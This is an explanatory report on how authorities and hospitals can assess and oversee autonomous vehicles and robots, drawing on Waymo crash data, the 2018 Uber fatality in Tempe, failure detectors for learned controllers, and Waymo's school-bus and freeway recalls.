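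The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's 404, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169. In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars were 40% less likely than human-driven ones to be hit from behind, which is evidence against the suspicion that cautious robots cause such crashes by braking abruptly. They were also 91% less likely to run into someone else.

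All this is strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people than average human drivers would on the city streets where it has been operating. The evidence doesn't cover other companies' cars, and IIHS limits its conclusion to the vehicles it studied.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

The company holds most of the data. Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA, including minor ones, and leaving out a crash with an injury would risk enforcement. It also publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat its counts. The mileage is the weak point because Waymo publishes it voluntarily. IIHS's research chief has said he hopes other companies will follow, and Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require mileage reporting. Until NHTSA does, a permit authority can make mileage reporting a condition of the permit.

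*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of all crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, the cars are relatively better at intersections. The method cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often overall, which is the first thing a permit authority needs to know.

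Critics also doubt the human benchmark. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo does not apply the correction to serious injuries.

Results for individual cities are less certain than the combined totals. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had data on few miles. Streetsblog USA suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes police would record. IIHS staff made these judgements by reading crash descriptions, a method they say will be unsustainable as fleets grow. A city should be cautious about using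 a national average to predict its own results.

Crash rates also miss dangerous events that end without a reported crash, such as the incursion on Route 101 in November. The benchmark excludes freeways as well. A fleet can therefore lower its average crash rate while developing a kind of failure that is rare among human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' related concern that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

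Waymo's defenders can argue that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicts, so closing the service over a hazard that has injured nobody would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. This is a good argument for keeping the city service open, but it doesn't apply to freeways, where the benchmark provides no comparison and the first collision could kill a worker behind the cones. California's decision to remove freeways from the permit but keep city streets fits this evidence.

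### Testing a case that the applicant wrote

A company writes its safety case to get a permit, so it has an incentive to look for evidence that supports its claims. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become unreviewed self-attestations. Listing defeaters (reasons a claim might be false) helps, but a company that writes its own may choose ones it can answer.

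The UN rules let the authority run confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the draft guidance, an assessor may choose scenarios inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it, and may run them in simulation. The assessor may also use scenarios from the safety case. Some should come from police, road crews or another operator's incident reports, because tests based only on the safety case would miss whatever the company missed.

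In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It demonstrated 6 of 14 driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations. Autoware.Universe is not the software of a commercial taxi service, so these results don't indicate how safe Waymo is. But the study shows that a third party can test a whole driving system and get a clear answer, at least when the system performs poorly, though finding the rare faults of a good system takes far more testing.

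### From open questions to permit conditions

By this stage the official should have a list of defeaters that nobody has fully answered. Some justify refusing the permit. The rest can become conditions of the permit, each tied to the doubt that prompted it.

For a freeway service, the official might find the evidence sufficient for ordinary traffic but not for night-time closures. The permit could then allow freeway driving by day, and at night only where the highway authority sends actual closure times to the fleet. The company would have to report its freeway mileage separately and report every entry into a closed lane, because crash counts omit entries that don't end in a collision. The permit could cap the fleet at 100 cars until they had driven enough miles to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers. It should also state in advance which events would suspend freeway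 driving.

A permit needs a separate condition for faults shared across a fleet, because a cap on crashes per mile does not limit how many cars fail at once. The European Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A city could ask for such a plan now, including how the company would move several hundred stopped cars off the road.

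### Evidence for robots that are not vehicles

Hospital, warehouse and home robots have no public record comparable to Waymo's. US employers must report a worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye to the federal workplace safety agency or its state counterpart, but those reports leave out robots' working hours and injuries to patients and visitors. A buyer can usually get certificates under machine-safety standards, results from simulated tasks and perhaps a small trial on hardware. The certificates are useful evidence about emergency stops, speed limits and contact forces, but weaker evidence about what a learned controller will do in an unfamiliar corridor. In the EU, such robots generally come under machinery law, which has its own requirements for putting them on the market.

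Comparing the robot with human porters is also harder, because the hospital would have to know how often its porters hit people with trolleys or deliver medicines late. It can start recording these incidents before the robot arrives, and a few months of records would give it a benchmark that no supplier can provide.

The zero-event bound works for trips as well as miles. A robot that makes 40 trips a day completes 3,000 in 75 days. If it hits nobody, the hospital can be 95% confident that its collision rate on similar trips is below one in 1,000. But if the robot encounters a taped-off corridor on only one trip in 1,000, it has done so about three times. Even if it responded correctly each time, its failure rate at tape could still be as high as 63%, at the same confidence level. The hospital would learn more by having staff spend an afternoon putting up tape in different corridors and repeatedly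 sending the robot towards it, with nobody on the other side.

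## Keeping people able to supervise and stop the robot

Permits often rely on a person to step in when a robot makes a mistake. A city may require remote staff for driverless taxis, and a hospital may ask nurses to watch its delivery robot. How much protection this gives depends on how long the person has to react, what they can see and what they are authorized to do.

### Four ways to divide control

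A person can approve each action before the robot takes it, or watch the robot and intervene when necessary. In remote assistance, someone elsewhere answers the robot's requests for help. The robot can also detect trouble and stop itself. Many services combine several of these methods.

| Arrangement | Time available | Information and authority needed | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each act | As long as the robot can safely wait | What the robot intends and what could go wrong; the power to refuse | A few. At 20 requests an hour and 30 seconds each, six robots would fill the whole hour |
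| A person watches and may intervene | A few seconds on a road, longer in a corridor | A constant view of the robot and its surroundings; controls that override it at once | Usually one |
| A remote person answers requests | Seconds or minutes, if the robot has stopped somewhere safe | Live video and correct local information; authority to advise, and sometimes to move the robot | Dozens, if requests are rare and short |
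| The robot stops itself | No human reaction time needed | Sensors that detect the trouble; somebody with authority to restart or move the robot | No fixed limit, until many robots stop at once |

Requiring a person to approve a robot's actions works best when those actions are dangerous but slow enough to leave time for a decision. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose that people make the final decision on every high-risk action, such as those of a surgical robot, and leave routine actions to the machine. They offer no data on how well this works. It cannot work for a self-driving taxi's emergency braking, which is high-risk but leaves no time to ask anyone. A nurse who has accepted 500 sensible requests from a robot may also accept the next one out of habit, without looking, so a hospital should occasionally insert a wrong request and record whether staff refuse it.

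A machine's speed greatly affects whether someone watching it can intervene in time. If a nurse notices a hospital robot heading for tape ten metres away at one metre per second, she has ten seconds to stop it. A car at 45 mph covers about 200 metres in that time.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to check the machine and take over when it fails. That person must handle the situations the designers did not know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Because the machine does the routine work, the person also loses the practice needed to take over well. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little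 happens.

Machine learning also makes robots harder to supervise. *The ironies of autonomy* argues that companies expect human operators to intervene in automated decisions even though they have no access to the statistical operations behind those decisions. Someone in the driver's seat of a self-driving car can see a pedestrian and brake, but may have no way of knowing that the software has mistaken the pedestrian for something else.

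Accident investigators use the term "automation complacency" when people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, typically because it rarely fails. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare.

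When a robot becomes more reliable, its supervisor can become less attentive and catch a smaller share of its failures. In a hypothetical example, a robot fails on ten of every thousand tasks and its supervisor catches eight of the failures. The supplier then reduces the failures to four, but the supervisor pays less attention and catches only two, so two failures still get through. A buyer should measure the robot and its supervisor together, because a lower failure rate for the robot alone does not show that fewer failures reach a patient.

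People also over-trust automation on real roads. In the 2016 Tesla crash, the car had rarely sensed the driver's hands on the wheel. Two years later, a camera inside an Uber test car recorded a professional operator's attention in more detail.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that was driving itself, with a camera inside and one operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. It was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her as she crossed the road with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and video.

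| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, outside the car's path | The car continued at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | A vehicle travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No response |
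| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | A one-second delay in emergency braking began |
| About 1 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | An alert sounded as the software started a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | A bicycle, in the car's path | The operator turned the wheel |

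Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it erased the record of her movement, then treated her as a new, stationary object or assumed that she would travel along the lane like other traffic. The designers had also given it no way to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

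During the one-second delay, which Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but the car did not alert them when the delay began. If the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

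The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

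Uber had removed several other safeguards. It had withdrawn the second operator in autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it simpler to record events. It also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

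Uber also did not check properly whether operators were watching the road. Supervisors could view the video from inside the cars but rarely did, and usually only after someone reported a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The operator in Tempe was not among them, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

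When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. A permit authority can ask for equivalent safeguards before testing starts, because none of them requires knowing how a particular crash will happen.

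### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal liability, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes,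 along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Vasquez's lawyer told the court that putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at, saying it was a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

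Elish's concept only partly fits this case. Vasquez probably had time to prevent the crash, and Uber's rules forbade her to use a phone, so she had more control than an operator who gets an alert a fifth of a second before impact. But Uber relied on her attention as the last safeguard, even though decades of research had shown that people's attention drifts in such a job. Punishing one operator does little to help the next operator do the same job safely.

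An overseer can look for a moral crumple zone before anyone is hurt. Wherever a safety case relies on a person to intervene, the company should show that ordinary staff intervene in time, even late in a shift and after many uneventful hours. It could stage failures on a test track and report how many the operators caught.

### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons, according to Liu and Xu. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they can call their own. Others have since applied the two conditions to cars.

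The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. A delivery robot that stops at tape because staff want people kept off a wet floor can meet the condition in an empty corridor at night, with nobody there to press a button. A robot that asks a nurse to approve each move may still fail it if she does not know what she is approving.

An assessor can test tracking by staging pairs of situations in which the reason for an action changes, and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes with it. The robot should stop for tape across the corridor but not for a roll of tape on a shelf. If it is waiting at the tape and a trolley with a patient comes up behind it, it should make room. In Tempe, a person in the road was a reason to slow down whether or not there was a crosswalk, but Uber's software had no reliable way to respond to that reason.

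The tracing condition requires that people be able to trace the system's actions back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. The assessor should ask, "Who knew the robot could do this, and what could that person have done about it?" The company should name someone for each serious hazard, and the assessor should interview that person. Naming the operator in Tempe would have been a poor answer. She could brake, but only people who had no part in driving the car could restore the second operator or the Volvo's emergency braking.

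Critics object that such conditions are too vague to audit. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and that its unclear scope makes it hard to use directly in policy or law. Two assessors could disagree about the same hospital robot. A manager may think that punctual deliveries are the relevant reason, while a cleaner cares more about the wet floor. Tracing also doesn't specify how much a supervisor has to understand, such as whether a nurse must know that the robot sometimes misses red tape or only how to stop it.

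A permit can make these conditions specific, though the objection is right about them as philosophers state them. For example, the hospital could require the robot to make way for a trolley in all 60 staged encounters, which would show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about one in 20 encounters of that kind. It could also require every nurse on the ward to show that she can stop the robot within five seconds. An auditor can check both requirements. Deciding which reasons should count is still a value judgement, which the hospital should make with the affected staff and patients.

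### Alarms for learned controllers

A supervisor does not have to watch constantly if the robot calls for help when it is about to fail. Researchers are developing failure detectors, which estimate during a task whether a learned controller will complete it.

One approach, called SAFE, detects likely failures from the controller's hidden state, the internal numbers it uses to calculate the robot's next movement. Engineers record many attempts, label each as a success or a failure, and train a small model to turn the hidden state into a risk score at every step. They then use successful attempts to set a threshold that changes during the task, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds it.

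The threshold is reliable only if the recorded attempts resemble those in real use. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) therefore added attempts with distracting objects in the scene, reworded instructions or both. They tested the resulting detector in simulation and on a real robot arm with two controllers. They averaged its F1 score over nine alarm settings. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are true.

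| Test | SAFE | SAFECAST | Raising an alarm every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every test. But on the real arm with π0, it still scored below a detector that raises an alarm on every attempt. Such a detector scores well there because more than half of the attempts failed, although it would be useless in a hospital. The scores are averages over nine settings, including some that a careful operator would not choose, so the best setting may do better than these scores.

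The simpler approach of raising an alarm whenever the robot meets something unfamiliar is not enough, because the robot may still succeed. In *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026), the robot controller OpenVLA succeeded on 751 of 1,400 simulated tasks with changed conditions, such as a moved camera or different lighting, so an alarm for every unfamiliar scene would have been wrong more than half the time. The paper's detector first identifies the kind of change, then follows the arm's movements and the controller's hidden state. After 60 of up to 220 movements, it achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen failing attempt has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one about 85% of the time.

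Neither study shows how many alarms would be true in everyday use, because that depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a hospital robot fails on one task in 100, and its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful tasks. In 10,000 tasks:

- 100 tasks fail, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 9,900 tasks succeed, and the detector raises a false alarm on 495 of them.
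- Of the 585 alarms, 90 are true, or about 15%.

A nurse who answered every alarm would find nothing wrong about 85% of the time and would probably start ignoring the alarms. In a test like that of Zhu and colleagues, where 649 of the 1,400 tasks failed, about 94% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

Catching more failures would hardly raise the share of alarms that are true, which would be only 17% even if the detector caught all 100. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% would instead raise the share to 48%. The hospital could also make false alarms less disruptive by having the robot slow down and check again at the first alarm, and call the nurse only if the alarm persists. Pausing for a second usually just delays a hospital robot, whereas a car at 44 mph travels about 20 metres during a one-second delay like Uber's.

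### Remote assistance

Waymo (2026) reported that in February it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Not every vehicle is on the road at once, so the number of active vehicles per agent is lower.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often the cars request help. Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides come to about 34 an hour for each agent. If one ride in ten led to a one-minute request, an agent would be busy for less than four minutes an hour. But if a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a city and 700 cars requested help at once, the last ones would get an answer after ten minutes. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned in early 2026 refused to say how often their staff help the cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A permit authority should require companies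 to report that figure and their longest waiting times.

The companies also give their remote staff different powers. The truck company Aurora told the senator that its specialists can only inform and advise, and that its design does not allow remote driving (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, only a US-based emergency team can move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

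Markey's report raises concerns about delays in the connection, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that gave figures. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. When a stopped car has sent a question, such a delay matters much less than whether the agent understands the scene. It matters more if the agent is steering, or if the car keeps moving while it waits for advice.

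A remote agent can give a self-driving car wrong advice even when the car is standing still. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus. The investigation is still open, and the preliminary account does not explain the agent's answer.

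All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin the software stopped correctly, but a remote agent's answer led it to break the law. The senator's report also criticises Waymo for employing half its remote staff overseas, where they need only a local driving licence, but the agent in this case was in Michigan, so stricter licensing might not have prevented the error. A more useful safeguard would be for the car to check the answer against its own cameras and, if the stop arms are still out, ask a second agent.

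Remote staff can also help after an accident. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The software had already braked without waiting for a person, and the agent handled the tasks that left time for a conversation.

### When stopping is dangerous

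Several companies told Markey that a car that loses contact with remote staff will usually pull over. Engineers call the aim a "minimal risk condition", a stable state in which the car is unlikely to cause a crash. But a car that stops in the wrong place can still endanger people, and a network failure could stop many cars just when nobody can reach them remotely.

An empty Waymo car blocked emergency crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building until a deputy constable got in and drove it away (DeLatte, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, 2026). In July 2026, NHTSA told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. Its administrator called the inability to respond properly to such scenes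 a "functional insufficiency" (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Texas responded to similar incidents with rules that will require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

These reports show that the problem recurs, but not how often it happens per mile or whether human drivers get in the way less often. A human driver can at least move when a firefighter shouts, but a driverless car needs a substitute, such as a phone line that a remote agent answers immediately, or controls that a police officer can use without training. Both need protection against misuse, since a thief could also use controls that work for any passer-by.

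Other robots have different safe states. A legged robot that loses motor power may fall on someone. A robot arm supporting a patient could drop her if it lets go, or trap her if it freezes. A wheeled hospital robot can usually stop safely, but not in front of a fire door or a lift that a surgical team needs. If its emergency stop also locks the wheels, staff cannot push it out of the way, so it needs a separate release they can find quickly.

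The hospital should therefore specify where the robot may stop, how it gets there if its connection fails, and who may move it. It can test these rules during a fire drill by leaving the robot in a doorway and timing how long the night staff take to move it without the supplier's help.

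## Monitoring the robot in service and checking repairs and updates

A robot that has passed its tests and drills will still meet situations nobody planned for. Suppose the hospital robot rolls through tape at two in the morning and stops beside a cleaner without touching her. The response could go through six steps:

1. The cleaner reports the near miss, and the ward saves the robot's log.
2. An investigator finds out why the robot kept going and whether it has done so before.
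3. The hospital keeps the robot out of corridors that staff tape off, or takes it out of service.
4. The supplier changes the software, the camera or the procedure for closing a corridor.
5. Someone other than the supplier's engineers checks that the robot now stops.
6. The hospital approves the new version and goes on collecting incidents.

For road vehicles, US law adds the recall, a formal duty to correct a safety defect in products already in use. Waymo has publicly gone through this process for two hazards, stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes. Each time, it identified a fault and updated every affected car within weeks, but more incidents followed.

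### What US companies must report

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order 2021-01, which it amended in 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if its automated driving system was running shortly before the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies report less serious crashes monthly. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026).

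The order covers crashes, so it misses most of what happened in the two Waymo cases. None of the 13 freeway entries in April and May 2026 caused a collision, and neither did the school-bus violations behind the December 2025 recall, so the order did not require Waymo to report them.

The public versions of the reports also omit details. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one about a Waymo car that collided with a passenger car on a freeway in Daly City, California, in April 2026. The narrative gives the time as 10:13 a.m., but the day, the interstate number and the name of the on-ramp are blacked out. Without those details, a researcher could not match the crash to a list of closures to find out whether a crew was working nearby.

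NHTSA also cannot assume that companies comply with its reporting requirements. In August 2025 it opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

Outsiders supplied much of the early evidence about school buses. Cameras on the buses recorded the cars that passed them, and the Austin and Atlanta school districts told Education Week (2026) that they had reported violations to local police, who issued citations to Waymo. Hospitals and warehouses have fewer outside observers, so overseers there depend more on staff reports and the robot's own log.

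A permit can require reports of specified events that cause no crash, such as entering a closed lane or passing a school bus with its stop arm out. The permit should define each event by something an outsider could see, such as a wheel crossing the line of cones. California's old rule on disengagements largely let each company decide what counted, and the resulting figures were hard to compare.

Companies can object that a duty to report near misses penalises whoever looks hardest for them. A firm with good monitoring will report more events than a careless one with the same cars. This is a problem if officials rank companies by the number of reports, but less so if they use the reports to find hazards and compare them with outside records, such as police citations, to see which company is missing events.

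### Who should investigate

Three bodies investigated Waymo's cars in these cases. The company's Field Safety Committee had the data and could act within days. NHTSA looked for a vehicle defect and could seek a recall. The NTSB looks for the probable cause and recommends changes to anyone who could prevent a repeat.

The school-bus event of 12 January 2026 in Austin supports the NTSB's broader approach. Waymo had already finished a repair meant to keep its cars stopped for school buses. The car stopped, and drove on only after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. An investigator who looked only at the driving software might have found that it worked as designed. The NTSB made both Waymo and the Austin school district parties to its investigation. It is also examining an event two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

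Independence also matters because a regulator that has issued a permit or accepted a repair has some interest in finding that it decided correctly, and the company has a much larger one. An agency that neither sells nor approves the cars can criticise both the regulator and the company, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash.

But independent investigations are slow. When the NTSB published its preliminary account of the Austin event seven weeks later, it had not yet determined the probable cause. It also cannot order anyone to make changes. A regulator should therefore restrict a dangerous service on preliminary evidence, then revise the restriction when the investigators explain what happened.

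No agency like the NTSB routinely investigates hospital robots. A hospital could ask a patient-safety team from another site to investigate an incident, and its purchase contract could require the supplier to hand over logs and pass on reports of similar events at other hospitals. Without those reports, ten hospitals might each record one odd incident and never learn that their robots share a fault.

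### The school-bus recall

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software update. Its cars already had a feature that made them clear the way for priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do, and by mid-September most of the fleet was using it. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

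The first event Waymo knows of took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. The company's field monitoring detected it without a police citation. In Atlanta, another car stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in response on 17 October, as recorded in its *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025).

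In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often, and traced the cause. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. Cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying still for a school bus.

On 24 November, a week after the repair was complete, Topka, an NHTSA official, was still asking whether Waymo had developed one. The email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), cited a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Topka asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after comparing the violations with how often human drivers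 pass school buses illegally. The next day NHTSA sent a formal request for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

Although filed after the repair, the recall put the cause and the completion date on the public record, where NHTSA could later check them against events. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair.

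The query does not establish that the repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public cannot see the total number of incidents. Most incidents could also have come after the repair simply because that period was longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Suppose police and schools recorded 10 violations in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 30 weeks of term. Most of the violations would have come after the repair, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half, from 1.1 to 0.5. The repair would be incomplete, because the cars would still be breaking the law, but it would have helped.

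Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. The company says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but those eight months include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. The recall filing lists 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, while the Austin district alone had documented 19 violations by late November.

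The query is also meant to establish what caused the later incidents. If most of them resemble the January event, retraining remote agents or having the car check their answers would help more than another change to the driving software.

### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have returned to freeways twice after entering closed lanes, and both times they did it again.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April to review these events, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 19 May, the day after the seven Bay Area entries, the committee restricted freeway driving again until it had found and dealt with the root causes.

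On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information, and on 8 June it decided on a recall. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update. Waymo called the problem "an area of improvement" at the time and stressed that it had limited its freeway service voluntarily, according to SelfDrivingCars360's *Waymo restricts freeway rides after robotaxis enter work zones*.

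NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency's acknowledgement of the recall, requires eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which is useful when a manufacturer has to persuade many owners to bring in their cars. Waymo owned all the recalled cars and had installed the remedy in 100% of them by the end of June, but that figure does not measure whether the new software keeps cars out of closed lanes.

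It did not do so reliably. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the November recall filing lists eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones. These may be the same three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame, though Potter dates that incident to 5 November. If so, the sources disagree about whether the cars entered before or after the update.

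The first incident in that list happened 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed, so an official who had declared the June repair a success after three months without an incident would have been wrong. The official would have needed to know how many closures the cars had passed in those months to interpret the lack of incidents.

The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways in the state on 11 November. Before it can return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, according to Paoletto. It can still test on those freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets while it evaluated its cars' performance, although no regulator there had ordered it to.

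The DMV's order changed who decides when the cars are ready. After the April and May incidents, Waymo set the conditions for resuming freeway service and judged whether it had met them. It had the best data, and each time it acted quickly and cautiously by taking its cars off freeways, but its judgment was still wrong twice. After a first recurrence, it seems reasonable for a regulator to set the conditions for return and have someone else check that they are met.

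On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy for it yet, so it was keeping its cars off freeways. The second concerned people who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update for the second recall on 6 November.

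Waymo calls the recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology. It says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars reduce the kinds of crash caused by impaired or distracted driving. The crash record on city streets supports the claim about reducing crashes. The absence of injuries among road workers is weaker evidence, because 24 entries into closed lanes in seven months are too few to show that such entries are safe.

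### Which vehicle count is right

Reports of these events give different numbers of vehicles, mostly because they describe different documents.

| Document | Vehicles | What the number covers |
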